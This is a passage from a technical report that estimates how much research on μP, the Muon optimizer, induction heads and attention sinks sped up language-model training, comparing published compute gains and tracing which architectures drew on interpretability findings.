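In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) extended the theory to Adam and turned it into a procedure: write the large model in μP, tune a small version of it, and copy the settings. They tested this on BERT, Google's 2018 text model, by training a version with 13 million parameters on 256 random combinations of settings. Each run used about 1/220 of the compute needed to fully train BERT-large, which has 350 million parameters, so the whole search used slightly more compute than training BERT-large once.

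With the copied settings, BERT-large reached a test loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 for a well-tuned published version. The same search improved BERT-base, which has 110 million parameters. Without μP, copying settings from the small model made training diverge at both sizes.

The larger test used a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters and a width of 4,096. Yang and colleagues tuned hyperparameters on a model with 40 million parameters and a width of 256, then used them to train the large model. The tuning took 7% as much compute as training the large model. The large model's validation loss was 1.98, against 2.03 for a new run with the original GPT-3 settings. On a range of language tasks it did about as well as the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3, though it did worse than the original 6.7-billion-parameter model on one task when the prompt included worked examples.

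With the low scaling exponent of 0.05 used earlier, that improvement is equivalent to using 1.6 times as much compute, or about 1.5 times after counting the compute used for the search. But Yang and colleagues disclosed two flaws in the comparison. Their model encoded the distances between tokens, while the baseline, by mistake, encoded absolute positions. Their model also used 32-bit numbers to avoid numerical failures, while the baseline used 16-bit numbers. Some of the gain may come from these differences.

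μP also makes a large training run a safer investment, much as scaling laws do, and a compute factor doesn't measure this benefit. Under standard parametrization, a wider model can do worse simply because its learning rate no longer fits, and a developer might take this for a limit of scale. μP removes this risk. With one fixed set of settings, wider models matched or beat narrower ones at almost every point in training, from width 256 to width 32,768.

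Yang and colleagues, five researchers at Microsoft and five at OpenAI, called the method the first major practical benefit of Yang's earlier theoretical papers. Microsoft announced the method in a blog post, *µTransfer*, saying that it could "accelerate research on enormous neural networks", including successors to GPT-3. The stated aims did not include safety.

### Who uses μP

Most public evidence that developers use hyperparameter transfer comes from models of moderate size. *GQA-µP* (Chickering, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers have trained models of at least 13 billion parameters with transferred settings. *Summer-22B* (2026) reports using μP to carry a video model's settings from 30 million to 1 billion parameters, and from 1,000 training steps to 100,000 with minimal adjustment.

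Some other developers use related methods, and some use no such method. According to Seo and colleagues, the developers of Falcon-H1, a family of models with up to 34 billion parameters, tuned 35 separate multipliers for the models' components, mainly for stability and performance rather than for transfer. The chip company NVIDIA tuned each size of its Nemotron-H models separately. Both model families are hybrids that combine attention with state-space blocks, which carry a running summary of the text.

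The companies with the strongest models publish little about their training. There is only circumstantial evidence that OpenAI used μP for GPT-4. OpenAI described training methods that behaved the same way at every scale, which would fit μP, and its researchers had helped to test μP a year earlier.

### Sixteen versions of the rules

Kalra and Barkeshli tested which of the four changes matter. Each change can be present or absent, which gives 16 combinations. They trained transformers of widths 128 to 2,048, up to about 1 billion parameters, and tried a range of learning rates and weight decay strengths for each. (Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at every step.)

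They described the loss near the best learning rate as a parabola:

$$L(\nu; n) = L^*(n) + \tfrac{1}{2} H(n)\,\bigl(\nu - \nu^*(n)\bigr)^2$$

Here $\nu$ is the base-2 logarithm of the learning rate, $\nu^*(n)$ is its best value at width $n$, and $L^*(n)$ is the loss at that value. Doubling or halving the best learning rate therefore raises the loss by $H/2$. Transfer works well if the formula fits the measured losses, if the same error in $\nu$ does not raise the loss more in wider models, and if the best loss remains competitive.

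Standard parametrization nearly matched μP on the best loss and also tolerated errors in the learning rate at large widths. But it was unstable, which made the loss curves noisy and the error of the fit about three times as large. Giving the embeddings a constant learning rate removed the instability and matched μP on all three criteria. Removing the constant embedding rate from μP caused the same instability.

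The other changes mattered much less or had mixed effects. The smaller initial output weights made almost no difference. Raising the layer normalization learning rate on its own made standard parametrization less stable. Adding μP's attention factor to standard parametrization made errors in the learning rate more harmful at large widths, but so did removing the factor from μP.

Timing within a run also mattered. When Kalra and Barkeshli lowered the embedding learning rate of a μP model early in training, its final loss rose by 0.1 to 0.2. They conclude that developers can skip most of μP and correct only the embedding learning rate. They ran each configuration once on a single dataset, so small differences between versions may be noise.

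These results also weaken the claim that the full theory was necessary, since one of the four changes was enough here for settings to transfer across widths. Yang and colleagues had argued that μP is the only rule of its kind that allows this transfer, but its derivation assumes that the number of training steps is small relative to the width, and real runs are far longer.

### Fitted learning rates

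Developers can also measure the best learning rate at several small model sizes and fit a formula, as they do for the loss. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with μP on mixture-of-experts models. In these models, a router sends each token to only a few of many feed-forward blocks, called experts.

They trained models of 0.55 to 3 billion parameters on about 120 billion tokens each and extrapolated the loss curves to 500 billion tokens. The best rate followed

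$$\eta \propto N^{-0.22} D^{-0.35}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens. Twice the parameters lower the best rate by 14%, and twice the tokens lower it by 22%. For the μP version, they tuned a model with 2 billion parameters and used published rules to extend μP to depth, weight decay and longer training.

The fitted learning rate did better than the μP rate at both target sizes, 4 billion and 12 billion parameters, after 500 billion tokens of training. Zhou and colleagues then trained the smaller models for another 100 billion tokens with a falling learning rate. The model with the fitted rate scored 43.5% on MMLU, a 57-subject exam, and the μP model scored 42.2%. On a Chinese counterpart, the scores were 42.8% and 40.6%.

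They also searched for separate learning rates for the embeddings, output layer, router and hidden layers. The best values were close to the single fitted rate, and a 4-billion-parameter model with separate rates had a final loss within 0.01 of that of a model with one rate.

Zhou and colleagues explain this by a change in model design since 2022. Their models use QK-norm, which normalizes queries and keys before an attention head compares them. With QK-norm, the attention scores did not blow up as the models widened, even under standard parametrization. Without it, the blow-up that Yang and colleagues had described returned. QK-norm, which developers now often include, thus does part of what μP does.

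Either method could require a lot of compute here. A full grid of the four model sizes and seven learning rates would take roughly as much compute as the 12-billion-parameter run itself, and a full grid of the settings considered for μP would take more than three times as much. A fitted law can at least be reused for several later models.

### How far the two results conflict

According to both papers, the complete set of μP rules is unnecessary. In runs with 20 tokens per parameter, Kalra and Barkeshli found that most of the versions had nearly the same best loss at large widths. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that a single well-chosen learning rate is hard to beat. The results differ mainly on embeddings, where Kalra and Barkeshli found that a separate, much higher learning rate matters a great deal, while Zhou and colleagues found no benefit from separate rates.

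Differences in the baselines may explain this. In Kalra and Barkeshli's standard version, embeddings always have the same learning rate as the hidden matrices, and this rate falls with width. Zhou and colleagues also used one rate, but they fitted it to models of several sizes with QK-norm and started all weights at a typical size of 0.02. The rules in Kalra and Barkeshli's paper give embeddings an initial size of one. At the same learning rate, an embedding that starts at 0.02 changes 50 times faster relative to its size, so it may not need a higher rate, though neither group tested this.

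The comparison by Zhou and colleagues is also weaker evidence about width than it seems. Their 4-billion-parameter model had only twice the parameters of the model they tuned, but its training was two and a half times as long. The original theory has no rule for longer training. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) found that μP's rates did transfer across width in mixture-of-experts models, while longer runs favoured lower rates. The μP models may therefore have lost because of the added rule for training length, though a developer still has to get both width and training length right.

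Other tests show that transfer depends on the type of model. *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (2026) reports that μP cut the drift of the best learning rate from a factor of 5 to a factor of 2 in models that predict users' actions from their past actions. But the loss was higher than with ordinary settings at every model size.

The theory also doesn't reliably predict where μP works. Developers usually check a μP implementation by measuring whether internal activations stay the same size as the model widens. Seo and colleagues' hybrids failed this check, yet the best learning rate under μP stayed the same across widths in all seven designs they compared. Chickering and colleagues studied grouped-query attention, a common memory-saving design in which several query heads share keys and values. Their models passed the check, but the learning rate did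 not transfer until they derived a new rule for those layers.

### Muon

A related line of theory produced a new optimizer, Muon, in 2024. Adam treats a weight matrix as a list of separate numbers, while Muon treats it as a whole. It keeps a running average $M$ of recent gradients. Any such matrix can be written as $U \Sigma V^{\top}$, where $U$ and $V$ contain directions and $\Sigma$ contains the strength of the gradient along each of them. Muon discards the strengths:

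$$M = U \Sigma V^{\top} \quad\longrightarrow\quad \Delta W = -\eta\, U V^{\top}$$

If the gradient has strength 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, plain gradient descent moves 100 times as far in the first as in the second, while Muon moves equally far in both. Computing $U V^{\top}$ exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates it with a few rounds of matrix multiplication, which AI chips do quickly. Practitioners usually train embeddings and other parameters outside the hidden matrices with Adam.

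The idea came from asking how to measure the size of an update. In *Modular Duality in Deep Learning*, Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse give each type of layer its own measure and look for the update of a given size that lowers the loss most. For a weight matrix they use the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector, and the best update is then $-\eta\, UV^{\top}$. They report that Muon, which they co-authored, uses their methods.

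Spectral norms connect Muon to μP. Chickering and colleagues restate μP as a condition on these norms. For a square matrix, the spectral norm of each update should stay constant as the model widens. Muon's basic update always has a spectral norm of $\eta$, so it meets the condition at every width.

Estimates of the gain vary. In *Muon*, Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) list a 1.35-fold improvement on the speed record for training a small language model. Franz Cesista, who co-wrote *Muon*, gives a factor of up to 2 in operations for larger models, crediting Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) also cites a factor of about 2 from a 2025 study. The more careful comparisons by Wen and colleagues and by Qiu and colleagues suggest a factor of 1.1 to 1.4 for models of just over a billion parameters.

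Qiu and colleagues got the higher figure by scaling the settings largely according to μP. They found that μP transferred learning rates almost optimally for Muon and similar optimizers, as long as weight decay was also scaled with width. So μP may be valuable partly because it preserves gains from other methods, a benefit that comparing learning rates for AdamW alone would miss.

Muon also takes more time per step than AdamW. On two small language models, *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) found that AdamW did better for the same training time, because the standard Muon code spent over half of that time on the optimizer. It did not test large models, where the difference can be much smaller. *DMuon* (2026) describes software for training on many chips that keeps Muon's step time within 2% of AdamW's on average.

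Companies have used Muon to train some of the largest openly released models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, which was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in the loss. Companies are unlikely to risk such expensive runs on an optimizer that their own tests don't favour, but their use of Muon doesn't show how large the gain was.

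### μP and Muon on the four questions

Neither method is an example of safety research speeding up capabilities. Yang and Hu wanted to understand what wide networks learn, and Yang and colleagues then wanted to make large models cheaper to tune. Muon was designed to make training faster.

In both cases, though, there is strong evidence that the method came from the theory. The theory of wide networks came first and specified how each learning rate should change, and experiments then confirmed that settings transferred where ordinary copying failed. The embedding result complicates this only slightly, because a constant embedding rate was one of the theory's predictions. Muon's developers trace their method to the theory.

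The size of μP's gain depends on what a developer would otherwise have done. The gain was perhaps 1.5× over the GPT-3 settings of 2020, though that baseline was flawed, and slightly negative against a carefully fitted learning rate in 2026. Muon's gain is probably between 1.1× and 2×. At Ho's current best guess for the pace of progress, a gain of 1.4× amounts to less than two months of progress.

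Without μP, developers would probably have found a substitute fairly soon. GPT-3's developers lowered the learning rate for larger models, and Kaplan and colleagues related it to model size in 2020. DeepSeek used fitted rules in 2024. T5, a Google model family, was trained with one set of settings from 220 million to 11 billion parameters, and Yang and colleagues think its optimizer may have supplied part of the right scaling by accident. Muon closely resembles Shampoo, an older optimizer that also treats each weight matrix as a whole. Either method could plausibly have been delayed by a year or two, but developers would have had partial substitutes during that time.

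## Induction heads and the design of new architectures

Unlike the theories behind μP and Muon, which had little to do with safety, the discovery of induction heads came from researchers at Anthropic who were trying to make language models safer. Within a year, other groups were using the discovery to design new kinds of language model. Critics of interpretability cite this case more often than any other.

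### The circuit on five tokens

An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. Suppose a model has read "Today Mr Patel thanked Mr" and must predict the next token. "Patel" is a good guess, because it followed "Mr" last time. The rule works for any pair of tokens, even a pair that never occurred in the training data.

In an ordinary transformer this takes two heads in different layers. A previous-token head in the earlier layer adds information about the preceding token to each position's residual stream:

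| Position | Token | Added by the previous-token head | Matches a search for "preceded by Mr" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Today | nothing | no |
| 2 | Mr | preceded by "Today" | no |
| 3 | Patel | preceded by "Mr" | yes |
| 4 | thanked | preceded by "Patel" | no |
| 5 | Mr | preceded by "thanked" | no |

The induction head runs in a later layer. At position 5 the current token is "Mr", so its query vector matches key vectors that contain "preceded by Mr". Only position 3 has such a key, so the head puts most of its attention there and copies "Patel", making it a more likely prediction.

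One layer is not enough, because a head scores each pair of positions using only what those two positions contain. Until a head in an earlier layer has run, position 3 contains "Patel" but nothing that connects it to "Mr".

### Phase changes and smeared keys

Anthropic researchers first described the circuit in 2021, in very small transformers without feed-forward layers. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) asked whether induction heads account for most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads further into a text. They wanted to reverse-engineer models to fix current safety problems and anticipate later ones. They also worried about in-context learning itself, because it makes a model's behaviour after a long prompt harder to predict. Their co-authors included Kaplan, McCandlish, Brown and Amodei, who had worked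 on scaling laws at OpenAI.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 transformers through training and measured in-context learning as the drop in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. In models with more than one layer, the drop grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4 in a short window, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. (A drop of 0.4 means that the typical probability of the right token is about 1.5 times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th.) Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models did not develop induction heads or much in-context learning.

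Two things can happen together without one causing the other, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture. They let each head blend the key of every position with the key of the position before it:

$$\hat{k}_j = \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + \bigl(1 - \sigma(\alpha)\bigr)\, k_{j-1}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a number that each head learns, and $\sigma$ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. If $\sigma(\alpha)$ is close to 0, the key at "Patel" is almost the key of "Mr", and a head can find "Patel" without help from an earlier layer. With these "smeared" keys, one-layer models did develop in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual.

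The strongest evidence came from ablations. Switching off the induction heads in small models without feed-forward layers removed almost all of the models' in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that their evidence for large models was only correlational. In a 13-billion-parameter model, they found heads that copied text and also translated or matched abstract patterns, but they did not run ablations on models of that size.

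The team used smeared keys to test an explanation and did not propose them as an improvement. Still, readers of the paper could see that one extra parameter per head let models acquire an important ability sooner.

### H3

The first researchers to build on this work wanted to replace attention. An attention head compares each token with all earlier ones, so a text twice as long takes about four times as many comparisons. State-space models avoid this by carrying a summary of fixed size, called the state, from one position to the next:

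$$x_i = A x_{i-1} + B u_i \qquad y_i = C x_i + D u_i$$

Here $u_i$ is the input at position $i$, $x_i$ is the state and $y_i$ is the output. The matrices $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$ are learned. The amount of computation grows almost in proportion to the length of the text, but in 2022 these models were clearly worse than transformers at language.

Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used two artificial tasks to look for the reason. In the induction task, a model must recall which token followed a special marker earlier in the sequence. In associative recall, the model reads a series of pairs, such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", followed by "a", and must answer "2". Fu and colleagues wrote that such tasks had been "proposed as a mechanistic basis for in-context learning in Transformers", citing Olsson and colleagues.

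Existing state-space models did badly, so the group designed a layer, H3, to do well. It combines a short-term memory, which holds the last few tokens and shifts them along one place at each step, with a long-term memory that lasts the whole sequence. Multiplications act as gates between them. When the model reads "2", the short-term memory still holds the previous token, "a", and a gate lets "2" into the long-term memory. When "a" comes up again, another gate lets "2" out. The short-term memory has the same function as the previous-token head.

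| Model | Induction task | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (state-space) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces plus two attention layers | | | 19.8 |
| H3 plus two attention layers | | | 19.6 |

Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. The accuracies come from two-layer models and the perplexities from models with about 125 million parameters. The tasks evidently exposed a real weakness, since H3 closed almost nine tenths of the perplexity gap between Gated State Spaces and the transformer.

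H3 alone performed worse than the transformer, and only the hybrid with two attention layers performed better. At the low scaling exponent of 0.05 used earlier, the hybrid's improvement corresponds to a compute gain of a factor of about 1.4. But combining the older Gated State Spaces layer with two attention layers also outperformed the transformer, with a gain of about 1.3. So the layer inspired by induction heads increased the compute gain by only about 7%, and most of the gain came from mixing state-space layers with attention.

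Fu and colleagues trained hybrid models with up to 2.7 billion parameters, which had lower perplexity than comparable public transformers. The 1.3-billion-parameter hybrid generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a transformer of the same size. That speed comes from the fixed-size state, which state-space models had before anyone tested them on induction.

### Hyena and Mamba

In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) replaced attention entirely with Hyena, which combines gates with long convolutions (weighted sums over all earlier positions). They described their test tasks as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability", the branch of interpretability that reverse-engineers a network's computations, and made the tasks harder by using longer sequences and larger vocabularies. On associative recall over 131,000 tokens, Hyena got 97.2% right and H3 got 0.6%.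 For a fixed sequence length, the models ranked in the same order on these tasks as on ordinary text, so the tasks could be used to screen designs with little compute.

Hyena saved only a modest amount of compute on real text. A Hyena model with 355 million parameters used 3.93×10¹⁹ FLOP to train on 15 billion tokens, while a transformer used about 1.2 times as much, 4.77×10¹⁹. Hyena's perplexity was slightly worse, 9.2 against 9.1. All of the saving came from avoiding comparisons between tokens, which make up a smaller share of the work in wider models. Hyena also used the chips less efficiently, and it became faster than FlashAttention only once sequences passed a length somewhere between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens.

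In H3 and Hyena, the rules for storing information are mostly the same at every position. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, argued that this is the wrong design for text, where some tokens matter much more than others. Mamba computes $B$, $C$ and the step size of the state update from the current token, so it can store a name and skip the filler around it. Gu and Dao credit this design to "intuition based on important synthetic tasks such as selective copy and induction heads". In selective copying, a model must reproduce certain tokens and ignore the irrelevant ones scattered between them.

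Their model with 3 billion parameters matched transformers twice its size and generated text five times as fast as transformers of similar size. If the models saw the same amount of text, this is about a twofold gain. Later comparisons with better-tuned transformers, described below, found a much smaller advantage.

Mamba also kept H3's short-term memory, which got less attention at the time. Mathematically, this memory is a short convolution, a weighted sum over the last few tokens. Later designs also use one, including Gated DeltaNet, which corrects what its memory already holds instead of only adding to it.

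### KV shifting attention

Xu, Cheng and colleagues at Baichuan, a Chinese AI company, applied the same knowledge to ordinary attention in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024). They observed that many people had analysed induction heads but few had used the analysis to modify transformers, and wrote that the earlier studies "motivated us greatly".

An attention head gives each position a key, which determines how much weight the position gets, and a value, which is the information that the head then copies. Xu and colleagues mix each key and each value with its predecessor:

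$$\hat{K}_i = \alpha_1 K_i + \alpha_2 K_{i-1} \qquad \hat{V}_i = \beta_1 V_i + \beta_2 V_{i-1}$$

Each head has its own four learned coefficients. If $\alpha_1 = 0$, $\alpha_2 = 1$, $\beta_1 = 1$ and $\beta_2 = 0$, the position of "Patel" has the key of "Mr" and the value of "Patel". A later "Mr" then attends directly to the position of "Patel". Olsson and colleagues' smeared keys are the special case in which the values are not shifted and the two key coefficients are positive and add up to one. KV shifting also allows negative coefficients, and some heads in the trained models had them.

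#### The one-layer theorem

Xu and colleagues define an ideal induction head for a sequence of token vectors $x_1, \dots, x_L$ as

$$\mathrm{IH}(x) = \sum_{s=2}^{L-1} \operatorname{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{x_L \cdot x_{s-1}}{\sigma} - m\,|L-s|\right) x_s$$

Each earlier position $s$ gets a score for how closely the token before it, $x_{s-1}$, resembles the current token $x_L$. The term with $m$ slightly favours recent positions, and the small constant $\sigma$ sharpens the differences between scores. The softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the output is the weighted average of the tokens $x_s$.

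The theorem states that one layer with one head of KV shifting attention computes this function exactly, using vectors no wider than the token vectors. An earlier theorem showed that two ordinary layers can approximate it with vectors twice as wide. The extra width lets each position hold both its own token and a copy of the previous one.

These results show that each construction is sufficient. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved that two ordinary layers need the extra width, and they rely on other researchers' proof that one ordinary layer is not enough.

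Small experiments agreed with the theory. On random sequences with repeated patterns, a one-layer model with KV shifting learned the task perfectly, and much faster than an ordinary two-layer model with twice as many parameters. On a task that required memorising fixed three-token sequences, where induction doesn't help, KV shifting made no difference.

#### The 2.9- and 19-billion-parameter runs

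The larger experiments compared models with and without KV shifting on eight tests, including MMLU.

| Model | Training tokens | Average, ordinary | Average, KV shifting | MMLU, ordinary | MMLU, KV shifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 billion | 340 billion | 32.48 | 36.46 | 29.43 | 36.20 |
| 2.9 billion | 500 billion | 36.45 | 38.57 | 37.26 | 40.88 |
| 19 billion | 160 billion | 36.43 | 37.74 | 39.22 | 42.87 |
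| 19 billion | 200 billion | 38.06 | 38.83 | 42.68 | 43.29 |

With KV shifting, the smaller model needed 340 billion tokens to reach the average that the ordinary model reached after 500 billion, about a 1.5-fold gain. The larger model's average with KV shifting was 37.74 after 180 billion tokens, so it passed the larger ordinary model's final 38.06 at roughly 186 billion, only about a 1.1-fold gain.

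Neither estimate is precise. Scores moved by several points between checkpoints, the data was private, and Xu and colleagues ran most experiments only once. The 19-billion-parameter models were trained on only about 10 tokens per parameter, half of what the Chinchilla rule recommends. The direction of the effect is better supported, because KV shifting lowered training loss in all five repetitions with a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

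Whether induction explains the gain is less clear. After training, only 17 of the 128 sets of keys and values in the 2.9-billion-parameter model had the arrangement of an induction head, with the key mainly from the previous token and the value mainly from the current one. In 102 sets, the key and value came mainly from the same token. Most of the new flexibility seems to have gone to blending neighbouring tokens in other ways.

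### Which released models use it

Baichuan used the idea in Baichuan-M1, a medical language model with 14 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens and released in 2025. The model applies a short convolution to keys and values, which reduces its reliance on induction heads, according to its model card. The three lead researchers on KV shifting also helped to build Baichuan-M1, so, as with GPT-3, the people who had the explanation could use it in the next model.

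The technical report *Baichuan-M1* (2025) cites the work on KV shifting as a source of the design. It also cites Primer, a 2021 architecture that Google researchers found by automated search. The released model's strong medical scores are weak evidence of the convolution's effect, since the model was also trained on an unusually large amount of medical data.

Other developers have arrived at similar designs. Inkling, an open model with 975 billion parameters, applies short convolutions to keys and values, and the 535-billion-parameter Marin model applies them to keys. Some models that combine attention with recurrent layers also use short convolutions. Qwen3-Next has Gated DeltaNet layers, and Falcon-H1 has layers from Mamba's successor, Mamba2. Both kinds of layer contain a short convolution of the type that H3 introduced to state-space models. Entrants in a public contest to train small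 models quickly have also used a "smear" module.

### Canon layers

The best measurements of what short convolutions are worth come from a project that did not start from induction heads. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models at Meta on artificial tasks, such as following a chain of up to 16 links without writing down the steps. Allen-Zhu considers associative recall too shallow to separate good architectures from bad ones. On the harder tasks, models did much better with what the paper calls Canon layers:

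$$h'_t = h_t + \sum_{k=0}^{3} w_k \odot h_{t-k}$$

Here $h_t$ is the vector at position $t$, the $w$'s are learned weights, and $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. Each position receives a weighted sum of its own vector and the three before it. Canon layers can go in four places in every transformer layer, including before the attention heads and inside the feed-forward part.

The exact weights hardly seem to matter, because even random averages of neighbouring tokens worked very well. The same study found that much of Mamba2's advantage comes from its built-in convolution. Without it, Mamba2 did no better than gated linear attention, a much simpler design that lets old information fade and adds new information.

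Results from models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens were too noisy to show most of these differences on ordinary text. So Allen-Zhu (2025), in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on one to two trillion tokens. With Canon layers, the 8-billion-parameter transformer reached the ordinary transformer's final MMLU score after 28% fewer tokens, a 1.4-fold gain in token efficiency. The reduction was 25% at 1.3 billion parameters and 32% at 3 billion, so it did not shrink with size. Canon layers made each training step 2 to 3% longer.

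This is stronger evidence than the Baichuan runs, because Allen-Zhu tuned the learning rate of every model, including the baselines. But the transformer recipe also changed how the heads encode position, so the convolutions may not account for all of the saving. A saving measured on one exam may also differ from the saving in loss.

The results count against Mamba's selection mechanism, which Gu and Dao had derived partly from the induction task. On 13 standard tests, an 8-billion-parameter Mamba2 model averaged 67.3 and an ordinary transformer 66.9. A refined version of gated linear attention with Canon layers averaged 68.0, while adding Canon layers to Mamba2 brought no improvement. Allen-Zhu suggests that much of the more elaborate machinery is only an indirect way of mixing neighbouring tokens. The comparison used a Mamba2 variant with feed-forward layers and half the usual depth, so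 the results may not apply fully to the original.

Induction-style tests also overstated how well models without attention could recall information. Mamba had solved the induction task on sequences of over a million tokens. Allen-Zhu gave the 8-billion-parameter models five people's birth years, interleaved with 2,000 tokens of unrelated text, and asked for one of the years. The transformers were right more than 97% of the time, but the best model without attention was right only 68.2% of the time. Without the unrelated text, every model was almost perfect. Evidently, an architecture that can learn a recall task when trained on it does not necessarily learn to recall as well when trained on ordinary text, which may be why the large hybrids keep some attention layers.

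### Whether any of it has lasted

Safety researchers argued about H3 soon after it came out. In 2023, one of them presented H3 and Hyena as the first real example of the danger that interpretability research could speed up capabilities. H3's designers had credited safety-motivated interpretability research, and their architecture might process much longer texts with less computation.

Another researcher replied that papers had credited interpretability with new capabilities before, but that none of those advances had contributed to a state-of-the-art model or kept working at larger scale. The researcher argued that H3 would probably fail similarly, because structure that people build into networks by hand usually loses to simpler methods with more compute. Exceptions include residual connections and layer normalization. The researcher conceded that a single lasting advance could have a very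 large impact, and that past failures are weak evidence about such rare events.

The reply has held up well for H3 and Hyena themselves, since neither became the basis of a leading model, but it is now too strong as a general claim. Short convolutions are part of open models with hundreds of billions of parameters, and Baichuan's researchers adopted them partly because of what they knew about induction heads. The saving from Canon layers also held steady in models of up to 8 billion parameters. Public evidence on savings stops at that size, so the use of short convolutions in much larger models doesn't show how much they save there.

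The survival of short convolutions is also not quite the survival of an interpretability result, because other people had found them useful first.

### Short convolutions before induction heads

Primer, a transformer variant, came out in September 2021, three months before Anthropic's first description of induction heads. A program found it by making changes to a transformer and keeping the ones that trained best. One change it kept was a short convolution on queries, keys and values. The search did not rely on a theory of why this would help, though induction heads later supplied part of an explanation.

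RWKV, a recurrent language model that Bo Peng began publishing in 2021, has a similar feature called token shift, which blends each token's vector with the previous token's. Xu and colleagues list RWKV among the precedents for their method, along with work on images, video and speech.

The tests and the selection mechanism also had precedents. Fu and colleagues took the associative recall test from a 2016 paper on neural network memory. Gu and Dao name QRNN, a 2016 recurrent network, among the models most closely related to Mamba's selective layer. Interpretability added a reason to believe that recall is central to language modelling, and so a reason to design for it.

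### Induction heads on the four questions

The researchers who discovered induction heads were trying to make AI safer, but those who used the discovery to design new architectures wanted faster or better models. This makes it a true case of a capabilities externality, unlike any of the work on wide networks.

KV shifting is close to ideal evidence that a design change came from research on induction heads. The explanation of these heads came first and identified a specific change, which worked. The evidence is not ideal because similar changes with other origins also work, and because most heads in the trained model did not use the shift for induction. The designers' words show that the research also influenced H3, Hyena and Mamba, but it provided ways to test these architectures rather than the designs themselves.

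The better-measured gains are factors of 1.1 to 1.5. At Ho's current best guess for the pace of progress, that equals two weeks to two months, and only part of that is due to interpretability. Mamba's factor of 2 would equal more time, but it has not held up against stronger baselines.

The evidence that interpretability research made these architectures arrive much sooner is weak. Developers who wanted short convolutions could have taken them from Primer or RWKV, and Allen-Zhu reached them another way. The discovery of induction heads probably brought Baichuan's version forward by a year or so, but that affected only one company. It may also have sped up the search for alternatives to attention by some months, since designers learned from it which weakness to fix, but researchers already had recall tasks and a strong commercial reason to make long texts cheaper to process.

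## Attention sinks, previous-token heads and faster training

H3 and KV shifting built on an explanation that other people had published. Engineers can also look inside their own trained networks for wasted computation and remove it. They have found two common kinds in attention heads: many heads put most of their weight on the first token of a text, which carries almost no useful information, and some do little except attend to the previous token. A public contest in training small models has measured the fixes' effect on training time to a fraction of a second.

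### Why heads attend to the first token

The softmax function turns a head's score $s_j$ for each visible position $j$ into a weight:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

A head's attention weights always add up to one, so it cannot attend to nothing. This is a problem when the head has nothing useful to add, such as when an induction head processes a token that has not occurred before. If there are five positions and each gets a score of 0, each gets a weight of 20%, and the head adds an arbitrary mixture of their information to the residual stream.

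Models learn to get around this by giving the first token a high score and a value vector close to zero. If the first of five tokens has a score of 5 and the others have a score of 0, the first gets 97% of the weight and the others get 0.7% each, so the head adds almost nothing. The first token works well for this because every later position can attend to it. Researchers call such a position an attention sink.

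Sinks tend to come with massive activations, which are single entries of the residual stream that grow far larger than the rest. Larry Dial, who experiments with language models in his spare time, examined one in a model about the size of GPT-2. It occurred only at the first position and reached about 3,000. When he scaled that entry up, attention to the first token rose in every head of every layer. Such outliers make it harder to store activations accurately in few bits. An 8-bit format covering −3,000 to 3,000 in equal steps has steps about 24 wide, so an ordinary entry of size 1 rounds to zero.

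### Keeping, replacing or gating the sink

The best-known early remedy was to keep the sink in memory. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) set out to run language models on endless text. A model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens, and the simplest way to limit the memory this takes is to keep only the most recent ones. But models broke down as soon as the first token was dropped. In the example above, losing it would raise the weight of each remaining token from 0.7% to 25%.

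Their method, StreamingLLM, keeps the first four tokens as well as the recent ones. When Llama-2-13B, an open model from Meta, could keep only 1,024 tokens, including the first four among them cut its perplexity from 5,158 to 5.40. Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position mattered much more than their content. Models ran stably on up to 4 million tokens and were up to 22 times as fast as when they recomputed the recent window at every step. The method makes models cheaper to run on long streams, but it does not make training cheaper or help a model recall text it has dropped.

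OpenAI replaced the sink in gpt-oss, the open models it released in 2025. Each head has a learned number $b$ that adds a term to the denominator:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{b} + \sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

If $b$ is 5 and five real tokens have scores of 0, the real tokens together get only 3% of the weight. This lets the head attend to almost nothing without using a real token as a sink. Evan Miller had proposed a version with $b$ fixed at 0 in a 2023 blog post. The larger gpt-oss model has 117 billion parameters, of which 2,304 are learned sinks, one for each of 64 heads in 36 layers. OpenAI has not published a comparison with the same model without sinks, so their effect on training cost is unknown.

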